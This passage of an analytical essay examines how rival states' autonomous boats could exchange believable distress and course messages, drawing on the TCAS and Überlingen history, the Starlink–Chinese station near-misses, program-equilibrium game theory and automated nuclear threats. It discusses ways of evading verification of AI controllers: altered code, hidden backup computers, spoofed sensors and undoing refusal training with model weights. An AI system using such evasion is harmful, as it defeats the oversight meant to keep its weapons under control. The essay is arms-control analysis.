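The messages contain nothing about where either aircraft is going or how its software works. The tie-break is arbitrary, since a higher address doesn't put an aircraft in a better position to change direction, but both units know the rule beforehand, so they don't have to negotiate.

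The FAA acknowledges that TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. TCAS also relies on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and not manoeuvring in a way that makes the advice ineffective. The FAA's safety study found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions, but that the total would be less than a tenth of the number without it.

### Überlingen and the order of authority

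On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian charter flight and a DHL cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both and for a late arrival that he had to follow on a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and his telephone system, so a colleague in Germany who saw the danger could not reach him.

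The FAA's accident review, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. With 43 seconds left, the air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems (TCAS) directed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the climb instruction, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. The DHL crew followed TCAS and reported their descent with 13 seconds left, but by then the controller was busy at the other screen. Both aircraft were descending when they collided, and all 71 people aboard died.

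The two TCAS units had correctly issued opposite instructions, and the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed them. But the crews had learned different rules. The Russian aircraft's manual called air traffic control "the most important tool" and treated TCAS as an extra instrument, while DHL's manual followed FAA guidance that put TCAS first. The equipment maker's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow it when the two conflicted.

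The same conflict had nearly caused a disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. An air traffic controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb, while a DC-10 descended as its own TCAS advised. The 747's crew dived under the DC-10 at the last moment, and nine people aboard were seriously injured. Japan did not make its recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, until a few weeks after Überlingen.

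German investigators recommended to ICAO that pilots be "required to obey and follow" TCAS advice whatever air traffic control tells them, according to FlightGlobal. On 13 March 2003, ICAO's council adopted stronger procedures, effective 27 November, with an emphasis on pilots following the advice and not manoeuvring in the opposite direction. Engineers revised the software in 2008 so that it can reverse its advice when one of two aircraft disobeys and both are climbing or descending together.

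The problem continued despite the rule. In June 2011, a crew near Bern began to follow TCAS and then switched to the air traffic controller's instructions. They came within 50 feet vertically of another aircraft that was 0.6 nautical miles away horizontally, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that the forum user Squawk7777 (2013) reposted.

The Überlingen collision poses a problem for governments that promise human control over every military decision. In the strait, A's boat and B's boat might agree that B's will turn north, and then an officer of B, who sees a different picture on his screen, might order it south into the path of A's boat. Keeping people out of the encounter would prevent this but would also remove the best check on faulty software. A better rule would let an officer order a boat to slow down, stop or hold fire at any time, since none of these does much to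 disrupt an agreed turn. An officer who wants the boat to turn the other way would first have to cancel the agreed turn by message.

### Satellites that belong to rivals

Satellite operators call a predicted close approach a conjunction. The US military checks every active satellite for possible collisions and warns the operators concerned, including China's. It provides the data in a conjunction data message, a standard format from the International Organization for Standardization. The message gives the time of closest approach, the expected distance and the uncertainty in each object's position, but does not require either operator to move.

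Both operators may therefore move their satellites into danger. Suppose two satellites are due to meet at the same height, and each operator raises its own by 500 metres. The satellites are then due to meet 500 metres higher, though they would have passed safely if only one had moved.

In December 2021 China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations complained in *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2021) about two Starlink satellites owned by the American company SpaceX. It said China's crewed space station had moved to avoid one on 1 July and the other on 21 October. The second was changing its orbit continuously, and China did not know its "manoeuvre strategy".

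In *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2022), the Permanent Mission of the United States to the United Nations replied that US Space Command had sent no emergency warning because it had not found a high probability of collision in either case. The mission also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact the military or SpaceX before complaining to the UN. China's foreign ministry said its officials had emailed several times and received no answer. A ministry spokesman added that the United States had no right to set the threshold for an emergency on its own, according to *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* by Zhao (2022).

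The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) includes an analysis of public orbital data by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell. He concluded that the July satellite seems to have made a small avoidance move at around the same time as the station, apparently without either operator warning the other. The October satellite seems not to have moved, and it and the station would have passed within a kilometre of each other. NASA considers moving the International Space Station when it expects an object to enter a box around the station 50 kilometres long and wide and 4 kilometres deep. A pass within a kilometre would fall inside that box, but the probability of collision could still be low if both orbits were known precisely, so the two governments may have been measuring different things.

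Software was already part of this dispute. In August 2021, SpaceX had told American regulators that its satellites could assess risks and plan avoidance moves without human input, under human supervision, and that by default they would be the ones to move. China could have kept its station on course if it had known and trusted this rule. With astronauts aboard and no direct contact with SpaceX, it had good reason to move anyway. In February 2022, China began publishing the station's orbit every day so that other operators could at least calculate where it would be.

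NASA and China's space agency had some contact before 2025, but it was poor. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, described it as "emails and dropboxes". When NASA expected a close approach, it would tell the Chinese, ask them to hold still and offer to move its own satellite. It often got no reply, and once the Chinese satellite moved despite the request. Drew told a conference in Sydney on 2 October 2025 that China's space agency had contacted NASA the day before, offering to move its satellite while NASA's held still. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* quotes him as saying "That's the first time that's ever happened".

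Drew's remark is the only public source for the story. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* reports the same speech, so it is not independent confirmation. If he was right, the agencies have found the simplest way to decide who should move, but it is unclear whether such exchanges have become routine.

Contact between the agencies also doesn't always reach companies. In December 2025 a Starlink satellite had a near miss with a spacecraft launched by the Chinese company CAS Space. The company responded that the case called for "re-establishing collaborations" between the two countries' commercial space industries, according to TechSpot. At the Sydney conference, Amazon's head of space safety had estimated that about 1,500 working satellites pass through the orbits of Amazon's planned network, and said it had contact details for only half of them. A manager at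 the Chinese company GalaxySpace had the same complaint.

### A minimal protocol for the strait

The following protocol is an invented illustration. It covers A's runaway boat and similar encounters, and it changes only how boats move. B's controller keeps its half-mile firing line throughout, so a false message can make B take a detour but can't make it hold fire. Whether B should ever hold fire because of a message depends on what would make the message believable, which is a harder question.

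A boat with a fault sends the first seven fields in the table. The boat that receives them replies with the last.

| Field | What the boat sends | What it reveals to an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number valid for one day, and the word "uncrewed" | How many boats are nearby; a permanent number would let B follow one boat for months |
| Time and serial number | When the boat sent the message, and its place in the sequence | Almost nothing |
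| Fault | Cannot fix position, cannot steer or cannot slow | Which boats are vulnerable, and perhaps whether jamming works |
| Intended course | Compass heading and speed | Where the boat will be, which helps anyone aiming at it |
| Distance | How far away other boats should stay | How much room the boat needs to manoeuvre |
| Officer alerted | Yes or no | Whether the link to shore works and, over many messages, how fast officers respond |
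| Expiry | 30 seconds after sending | Nothing useful |
| Acknowledgement | The serial number received, and the receiver's own course | The range at which its radio can receive |

The boat sends no coordinates because it has lost its position. Its compass still gives a heading, and B can match the heading and speed to a track on its own radar. The format has no field for the state of the boat's weapons. A wants B to know that they are locked, but B cannot check this.

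Each boat signs its messages with a secret digital key. Before deployment, the two defence ministries exchange the matching public keys, which can check a signature but can't create one. Every boat has a different key, so if B captures one boat and extracts its key, A can cancel that key without replacing the rest. The time and serial number let a receiver reject a genuine message that someone has recorded and sent again. The boats don't encrypt the messages, because nearby fishing vessels also need to know when a boat is out of control.

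The time limits must fit within the three minutes before A's boat reaches B's firing line. It must send its first message within 10 seconds of detecting the fault and repeat it every second. B's controller must acknowledge within 2 seconds, state which way its boats will turn, and alert an officer. A's controller also alerts an officer if its link to shore still works.

Suppose B's boats are moving at 30 knots, at right angles to the intruder's course, 20 seconds after the fault. The intruder is then a little over 1.8 nautical miles away, and if it holds its heading it comes no closer than about 1.3. With the lights described earlier, the closest approach was about one mile if B's boats recognised them after a minute. The protocol therefore adds only about a quarter of a mile in clear weather. It would help more in fog, when B might not see the lights until too late.

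The protocol also prevents the two sides from turning into each other. A boat that states a course must keep to it until the message expires or the boat sends a correction, even if its navigation recovers. If two working boats propose turns that would bring them together, A's boat changes its turn on odd dates and B's on even ones. TCAS decides which aircraft changes by using their permanent addresses, but rival states might resent a rule that always made the same side give way in waters both claim.

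Once the boats have separated, both sides keep them at least one mile apart until the fault clears or a recovery vessel arrives. B may not approach the faulty boat to inspect it. Each message expires after 30 seconds because a boat at 30 knots covers a quarter of a mile in that time, so older information about its course is of little use.

### What each side does when no answer comes

More acknowledgements can't remove all doubt. Computer scientists illustrate this with two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The general who sends the last message never knows whether it arrived, so the two can never both be certain of the plan. Similarly, when A's boat receives B's acknowledgement, it knows that its message arrived, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement did.

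Repeating a message helps against ordinary radio faults. If one message in ten fails at random, the chance that five in a row all fail is one in 100,000. But a jammer could block all five, so every step in the protocol must be safe for one side to take even if the other has heard nothing. B's turn away from the intruder meets this test, and so does a rule that A's boat slows down if it can.

If A's boat receives no acknowledgement within 5 seconds, it treats its message as not received. It keeps sending the message, shows its lights, and slows or stops if its engine still responds. It doesn't start an avoidance turn, because B's boat may have received the message and already be turning in response.

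If B sees an approaching boat that sends nothing, its controller asks the boat three times within 10 seconds to identify itself. If no answer comes, the controller moves B's boats away and alerts an officer, but it must keep its existing firing line. If it moved the line outward in response to silence, anyone who jammed the radio could make B's boats fire earlier, and so could a fault that disabled the radio and navigation together.

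The two groups should also exchange a test message whenever they come within radar range of each other, so that an officer can judge how significant a later silence is. The Moscow–Washington operators exchange one every hour.

### What the messages give away

The fault field reveals the most to an opponent. If B runs a jammer for an hour near 20 of A's boats and three report that they cannot fix their position, B learns that its jammer affects about 15% of the boats, which could help it plan an attack. A might reasonably refuse to join any protocol that gave B this measurement.

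A narrower rule, under which a boat reports a fault only if its course would bring it within a mile of another vessel, would reduce the problem. B would then learn about a fault in a boat already heading towards it, whose odd behaviour it could see on radar, but not about a broken receiver on a boat ten miles away. The reports should also name effects rather than causes. A report that a boat "cannot steer" would not reveal whether it has a jammed rudder, a software fault or damage from an attack.

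A field is generally safe to share if the opponent's sensors would reveal the same information within a few minutes. Identity, heading and speed usually pass this test because radar will already have revealed most of them. The officer's response does not pass, and A could leave it out without much loss, although B would then not know whether anyone on A's side was trying to regain control.

B may learn more from a year of A's messages than from any single one. It could count A's boats and work out which ones break down most often. Changing the boats' identity numbers daily makes this harder, but B may still recognise individual boats by small differences in their radio signals. Space operators make a similar compromise. The United States, for example, publishes the orbits of thousands of satellites but withholds those of its secret ones, so other operators can't fully check for collisions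 with them.

If government A is preparing to attack government B, switching off the protocol's messages the night before would warn B, so A may continue the normal exchange of tests and acknowledgements as the attack begins. B should therefore take routine messages as evidence that the radios work, but never that A is peaceful.

### Why civil success may not transfer

TCAS works because everyone in the encounter wants the same result. No airline gains by forcing another aircraft to descend, but a state that claims a strait may want its rival's boats to leave. If B's boats move away whenever A reports a fault, A could repeatedly report false faults to clear the water in front of its patrols. B could limit the damage by returning to its position when each message expires and by raising repeated reports at an annual review, but it would still lose time and perhaps prestige.

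TCAS also depends on a common standard for frequencies, message formats and tie-breaks. By contrast, the United States and China could not agree after the Starlink encounters on what distance counts as too close. Even in aviation, two aircraft collided despite correct TCAS instructions for one to climb and the other to descend, because their crews' manuals had different rules on whether to obey.

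The certification of TCAS is even harder to copy. Its developers ran millions of simulated encounters, tested prototypes on airline flights and required approved equipment. No regulator has authority over both A and B, and neither would let the other examine its controller. Either could also change the software after a successful test. An airline can accept that TCAS occasionally causes a near-collision because it prevents many more, but a government that lost a boat while following the protocol might suspect that its rival had designed the failure.

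Despite these objections, opponents do share an interest in some narrow cases, and a protocol can be limited to those. A satellite collision would destroy both spacecraft and scatter debris that threatens other satellites. When China offered to move its satellite in 2025, the two agencies only needed to know which satellite would manoeuvre. Neither had to trust the other's general intentions or reveal how its spacecraft worked. Civil aviation gives similar evidence, since airlines from countries hostile to each other rely on the same messages.

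This argument is strong for a broken boat in peacetime, when A wants the boat back and B has nothing to gain from sinking it. It is weaker once either side is blocking the other's boats on purpose, and it fails if A has decided to attack. The satellite case is also easier because the agencies were arranging a civilian manoeuvre and orbital motion is predictable enough to give operators hours or days to act. China's station moved almost 19 hours before the predicted encounter in October 2021, while the boats in the strait have three minutes.

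The lack of a common standard may be the easiest obstacle to remove. TCAS spread partly because it used transponders that airliners and military aircraft already carried. The FAA and the airlines had rejected earlier designs that required the same new equipment on both aircraft and gave too many false alarms. A boat protocol could likewise use ordinary marine radio. A and B could test it by each bringing a radio to a neutral port and checking that the two radios can read each other's messages. This would show that the link works without opening either controller, but not that the boats follow the protocol.

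In 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* called for "AI-compatible communication protocols between nations" before states deploy autonomous weapons. It focuses mainly on what follows an accident. Governments usually settle misunderstandings by presenting evidence until they agree on an explanation, but AI models' failures can be hard to explain, and a state may be unable to promise that they won't happen again. The paper doesn't design a protocol. It acknowledges the objection that openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and answers that all sides will have to compromise.

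A "cannot steer" message would not provide the explanation the paper calls for, since A may need weeks to find out why. It could still stop the boats from colliding in the meantime, and it would give both governments a signed record of what each boat reported and when. The demand that protocols come before deployment is already too late for some systems, but it is sound for the rest. Aviation made its collision system compulsory only after several disasters, and settled whether pilots should obey it only after another 71 people had died. Rival states may not get the chance to learn from accidents this way, because the first serious one could start a war.

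## What would make a machine's message believable

The digital signature on a distress message from A's runaway boat lets B's controller authenticate the message, that is, confirm that it came from one of A's boats. The signature doesn't show that the boat has lost its navigation, because A can also sign false messages.

Credibility depends on whether a report is true and whether the sender will keep a promise. "Weapons locked" is a report about the present, which a sensor or an inspector might be able to check. "Weapons will stay locked for an hour" is a promise, which A could make sincerely and still break ten minutes later. Some actions are credible without a signature. If the boat cuts its engine and drifts, B can see that it has stopped, whoever controls it.

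### Cheap talk and costly signals

A distress message is cheap talk if an attacker can send it without effort or risk. If all broken boats and attackers send the same message, receiving it doesn't change B's estimate of the chance of an attack. In the earlier example, that estimate was one in three, which was high enough to justify firing.

An unverified message is believable when the sender would gain nothing by lying. Two boats trying to avoid a collision can believe each other's stated turns, because a boat that announced a turn to the north and then went south would put itself at risk. A request to hold fire is harder to believe because an attacker would gain a great deal if B believed it.

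A costly signal is believable because sending it hurts a dishonest sender much more than an honest one. Suppose A and B agree that a boat in trouble will slow to 5 knots and turn side-on. A broken boat loses little by this, while an attacker loses its surprise and becomes an easy target. Suppose also that one in three approaching boats is an attacker, and that nine in ten broken boats can comply but only one in ten attackers would. The chance of an attack then falls to about 5% if the boat complies and rises to about 82% if it doesn't. A broken boat that can't slow down because its throttle is jammed therefore looks more dangerous than it did before the two sides agreed on the signal.

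Automation weakens several of the signals that states have used to show resolve. Risking a drone shows less determination than risking a crew, as some players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames recognised. Mobilising troops also shows resolve because it is expensive and disrupts many lives. Moving a thousand drones out of storage disrupts far fewer, so an opponent learns less from it. Automation weakens a leader's public threats less because a leader who backs down still loses face, although he can now blame the software.

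Signals of reassurance lose less credibility when a boat has no crew. A boat that stops within range of B's guns gives up its chance of a surprise attack, whether or not anyone is aboard. But if A has hundreds of cheap boats, it can sacrifice one as a decoy, so B also has to watch the rest of the group.

Patell and Guest examine which losses a state could accept to make a promise of restraint believable. They consider a United States that has far more powerful AI than its rivals and wants to convince them that it won't use this advantage to threaten their survival. They find that losses a state takes regardless of what it does later are poor evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from appearing harmless. In the strait, if A is planning a surprise attack that is worth 30 boats to it, A will scrap 10 boats to make B lower its guard.

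A penalty that falls on a state only if it breaks its word can make its promises believable, provided the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking them. The usual penalty is damage to reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country benefited. They consider a material penalty more promising. A state could deposit assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. The difficulties they list are deciding when to return the assets, setting the size of the deposit, and stopping a powerful state from seizing it back.

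The size of the deposit is less of a problem in the strait than in their case, because a faked distress signal might gain A only a few boats. A deposit worth 20 boats, held by a neutral country, could outweigh that gain. The neutral country would still have to decide whether a signal was fake or the boat had broken down. The deposit also couldn't deter A just before a war in which 20 boats no longer mattered.

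A state's intentions can also change after it makes a promise. Patell and Guest point out that officials are replaced, and that the same officials may want different things once they have more power. A's present government may be sincere about its firing rules but lose the next election to a party that would change them.

### Programs that read each other

A commitment deals with this problem by restricting what A can do later. Software seems well suited to this, because a program's future behaviour is written in code that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea back to a 1988 article by Howard.

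Suppose A and B each decide whether to jam the other's satellite navigation during a patrol. The first number in each cell is the result's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B leaves its jammer off | B jams |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves its jammer off | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A jams | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains 1 by jamming whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so each jams and gets 2. Each would get 3 if neither jammed.

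Now suppose each side submits a program that can read the other's before acting. Both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, leave the jammer off. Otherwise, jam." The two texts match, so neither side jams and both get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a difference and jams. A then gets 2 if its new program jams and 1 if it doesn't, so A can't gain by switching. The same is true for B, so cooperation is stable even in a single encounter, where neither side can retaliate later.

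The comparison is purely textual, so neither program has to predict what the other will do. This avoids an endless loop in which each predicts the other's prediction.

Cooperation is only one of the stable results. If B's program always jams, A's best reply is to jam too. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any result that gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 2 in this game. In one such result, A jams half the time and B never does, so A averages 3.5 and B only 2. Readable code can therefore enforce a bargain, but the two sides still have to agree on which one.

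Exact matching is also fragile. If A's engineers correct a spelling mistake in a comment, the texts no longer match and B starts jamming, although A's program behaves as before. Two rival militaries would almost certainly have different programs from the start, written for different equipment.

Later versions therefore examine what the other program does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. An opponent can't exploit it, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too.

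Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when they meet if the limit on proof length is high enough. This outcome is less obvious because each copy seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on without end. The reasoning uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. "Both copies cooperate" is such a statement, since a short enough proof of it would make both copies cooperate.

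Programs can instead simulate each other, but if each simulates the other in full, the simulations never end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move, but in a small random share of cases cooperates without simulating, which ends the chain of simulations.

Rival militaries are unlikely to show each other their complete programs, but Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program has only some evidence about which program it faces. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible and more likely to emerge. This suggests that A and B might gain something by disclosing part of their rules. However, the experiments used a known list of simple programs, and B can't list every controller that A might have built.

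### Disclosing information on agreed terms

A shared rule doesn't help much if the two sides disagree about the facts, and each has the incentives Fearon described to misstate its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the theory of readable programs to this problem. In their model, a program can reveal private information on condition that the other program is committed to certain behaviour. They prove that under some conditions this lets the two sides reach an efficient result without a mediator.

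Suppose A and B want to divide patrol hours in the strait according to how many boats each can keep at sea. A has only 12 working boats and fears that B would exploit this if it knew. A's program could be written to disclose the number only if B's program is bound to disclose its own and to use both numbers only to divide the hours, so that B's program couldn't exploit A's weakness.

The scheme works only if each program can check the other's figure. Binding a government is also much harder than binding a program, because an officer of B who sees the number 12 on a screen can't be made to forget it. The programs could therefore pass the figures to a sealed computer that releases only the division of hours, though B might still work out A's figure from the result. This approach is better suited to information that loses its value quickly, such as tonight's patrol strength, than to information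 about a lasting weakness in the software.

### Making a failed bargain less destructive

Even with readable programs and accurate information, two controllers may insist on incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to limit the damage. In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a representative decide whether to demand it. If both demand it with armies, the resulting war is worth −3 to each country. The countries could instead tell their representatives to send no army but to treat a clash of demands as though it were still worth −3. The representatives should then bargain as they would have before. If both still demand the desert, the countries have a harmless dispute instead of a war.

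This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no side worse off however the representatives bargain. Neither country has to estimate how likely a clash is, because the change affects only what happens after one.

Suppose each controller in the strait can either press for a patrol station or yield it. If both yield, each side gets a result worth two boats. If only one presses, its side gets a result worth four boats and the other gets nothing. If both press, they fight with live weapons and each side loses six boats. The governments could agree to fight with nets that tangle propellers instead, so that each side loses only one boat in a clash. But if the controllers' calculations include this smaller loss, they will press more often.

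The table assumes that each controller presses at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its own behaviour.

| Instruction to both controllers | Chance that each presses | Clashes in 160 encounters | Boats each side loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight with live weapons | 1 in 4 | 10 | 60 |
| Fight with nets and count a clash as one boat lost | 2 in 3 | About 71 | About 71 |
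| Fight with nets but count a clash as six boats lost | 1 in 4 | 10 | 10 |

Switching to nets alone would increase each side's losses from 60 boats to about 71. Telling the controllers to keep treating a clash as seriously as before would reduce them to 10.

Several conditions must hold to ensure that neither side can lose by agreeing. Each side's instruction must take effect only if the other side has given the same one, because a group armed with nets would lose badly to one with guns. A clash with nets must leave both sides better off than a clash with guns would, including the side with the more expensive boats. The controllers must also bargain exactly as they would have with live weapons. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this by assuming that representatives ignore options that are always worse and play games with the same structure in the same way. They acknowledge that context and labels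 can affect how people play. A controller trained on simulated gun battles might also behave differently when its sensors detect nets.

Another condition is that governments don't change how they use their controllers. Once they know that a clash means the loss of one boat, they may give the controllers more aggressive goals or send them into the strait more often. The guarantee is only relative to what the controllers would have done without the new instruction, so it doesn't cover a change in what governments ask of them. If encounters became six times as frequent, each side would lose as many boats as before.

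DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that renegotiate. Each program first computes the default outcome, and if that outcome is wasteful for both sides, the programs replace it with one that is better for both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe improvements that rest on promises the other side can check after the event. Such promises suit rivals who refuse to reveal their code, since B can see whether A's boats used nets or guns. But the check comes too late to protect B's first group of boats, so B might accept such promises for only a few boats at a time.

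### Whether the code on show is the code in the boat

All these schemes assume that each side can see the other's real instructions. Tennenholtz's programs run on a shared computer, which guarantees this. A and B have no such computer, so B has to be sure that the code A shows is the code its boats are running, and that A won't change it later. A has to be sure that B can't use the code to work out how to defeat the boats.

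Inspectors could read A's code in a guarded room, build the program themselves and compare it with the copy aboard a boat. Software engineers routinely make such comparisons. But if A has altered the code in 5 of its 50 boats, inspectors who pick 5 boats at random will miss all the altered ones about 58% of the time. A could also change the code in every boat after the inspectors leave, or hide a second computer that takes over in a crisis. If the controller is a large neural network, inspectors may confirm that they have the right file and still be unable to predict what it will do.

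According to Patell and Guest, a rival has to believe both that the AI systems it knows about lack a dangerous ability or tendency and that no hidden systems exist. They consider both claims hard to verify and describe the technology for verifying the first as still fairly new. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the model's internal parameters can undo this training with few resources.

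A cryptographic commitment helps with changes to the code. As *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains, the sender first sends a string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, and later opens the string to prove that the data are the original. A could give B such a string for its firing rules in January and open it after an incident in June. B would then know that A had not invented the rules after the incident, but not whether the boat had followed them. The secrecy depends on B's limited computing power, because perfect concealment is impossible over an ordinary error-free link without further resources, according to *Multiuser Commitment over Noisy Channels* (2024).

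Cryptographers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to establish some facts about hidden data without revealing the data. In principle, A could use one to prove that its secret code contains a rule against firing on drifting boats. These proofs work for limited calculations, but no military is publicly known to have used one for a weapon's controller.

Trusted hardware can help show what code a machine is running now. A protected chip measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the chip's owner can't easily extract. Commercial computers already do this, but researchers with physical access have broken several such chips, and A would have physical access to its own chips for years. The two sides would also have to agree on who makes the chips. B would suspect a chip made by A of signing false measurements, and A would suspect one made by B of containing a hidden switch.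 Chips that could also enforce limits on what AI systems do might still need "several years" of development, according to work that Patell and Guest cite.

| Method | What works today | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Comparing a program with an approved copy | Predicting what a large neural network will do; ruling out hidden systems |
| Cryptographic commitment | Proving that a file has not changed since a given date | Proving that a boat followed the file |
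| Zero-knowledge proof | Proving facts about limited calculations | Proving how a whole controller behaves |
| Trusted hardware | Reporting which software a commercial computer has loaded | A chip that two rival militaries both trust |

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. A could avoid part of this problem by disclosing only a small, separate program placed between its controller and its guns, with a few simple rules such as "never fire on a boat that is drifting with its distress lights on". The controller would have to send every firing command through this program. B's inspectors could examine it thoroughly without seeing A's tactics or how A finds targets.

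The disclosure would still tell B when A's guns won't fire. B could send an attacking boat that drifts towards A's group with its lights on and starts its engine at the last moment. A should therefore disclose only rules that are hard to exploit. For example, A could add that the protection ends when a boat restarts its engine, and keep its own boats far enough away to have time to respond.

States already fit locks to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. Patell and Guest cite these locks as evidence that a state can credibly lock its weapons, but note that they restrain individuals and leave the military as a whole free to fire. They also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. The owner might fool the weapons' sensors to strike first, and an enemy might fool them to keep the weapons locked. During negotiations, each side would also favour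 conditions that it privately knew how to fake.

Patell and Guest expect a geographic limit to be easier to agree on, since the weapon only has to determine its own location. The comparison is sound, but A's runaway boat shows that a weapon can also get its location wrong. If B spoofs the satellite signals, it could unlock a weapon in the wrong place or lock one that A needs. The boat should compare satellite positions with its own record of speed and heading, and keep its weapons locked if the two differ. A might reject this rule because it would let B disarm A's boats by jamming them.

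### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Whatever makes a promise of restraint believable can do the same for a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that readable code may make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive. An opponent knows that a government may hesitate to carry out a threat that would bring disaster on itself, so the threat is more believable if a machine is programmed to carry it out regardless.

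During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once its operators had switched it on, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether full automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. People in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft. They then read one version of an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.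 Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft anyway, and said whether they would support NATO doing so.

The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of a mistaken launch about 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. Of those who read about the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

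In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the test on about 1,060 people, after removing a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions. The MPs found the two threats about equally believable (39.1% for the automated one and 38.5% for the other), but were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when they couldn't reason with the opponent, or that they expected to find it easier to justify backing down.

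The evidence that automation makes threats more believable is therefore mixed, and weakest among the people closest to real decisions. The design also favoured the automated threat, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real opponent would have to confirm this itself, and software is difficult to verify. In the studies, explicit threats consistently had an advantage over vague ones, whether or not a machine would carry them out. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated launch systems, and warn that they could raise the risk of nuclear use.

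In the strait, an automatic threat could be tempting at much lower stakes. Suppose A shows B that its controller will always press for the patrol station and that nobody can change this. B's best reply is to yield, so A gets four and B gets nothing. B could have done the same to A, so each has a reason to commit first. If each side needs ten minutes to verify the other's code, both may commit to the same demand before either learns that the other has done so, and each then loses six boats.

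Committing can look sensible even though both sides see this danger. If neither commits, each side gets an average of 1.5 from the ordinary contest with live weapons. If A waits and B has committed, A yields and gets nothing. On these figures, A does better to commit whenever it thinks the chance that B has already committed is below about 29%. Each side gains more from committing when it thinks the other is less likely to commit.

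A and B could reduce this danger by agreeing that no commitment takes effect until both sides have seen it. Each would send the other its demand sealed with a cryptographic commitment, and then both sides would reveal their demands at the same time. If the demands conflicted, both would lapse, or the programs would renegotiate in the way DiGiovanni and colleagues describe. This agreement would remove the advantage of committing first, but a side that expects to be faster has little reason to sign it.

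Governments could allow machines to make binding promises to hold fire while letting a person cancel any threat. A government that gives up irrevocable threats loses some bargaining power but keeps the chance to stop its weapons if the signal that triggered them turns out to be false.

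## How a machine can misread a signal

An honest signal can still fail. Suppose A's boat loses track of its position while heading for B's group. As the two states agreed, it slows to 5 knots, shows two red lights one above the other, and radios that it cannot fix its position. B will treat the boat as broken down only if six things go right. The signal must be clear, B's sensors must pick it up, and B's classifier, the software that labels what the sensors detect, must recognise it. Nobody must have blocked or faked the signal, both sides must use the same code, and B must draw the right conclusion about who or what chose the boat's behaviour. If each step works 95% of the time, independently, B reads the signal correctly about 74% of the time.

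### From A's boat to B's decision

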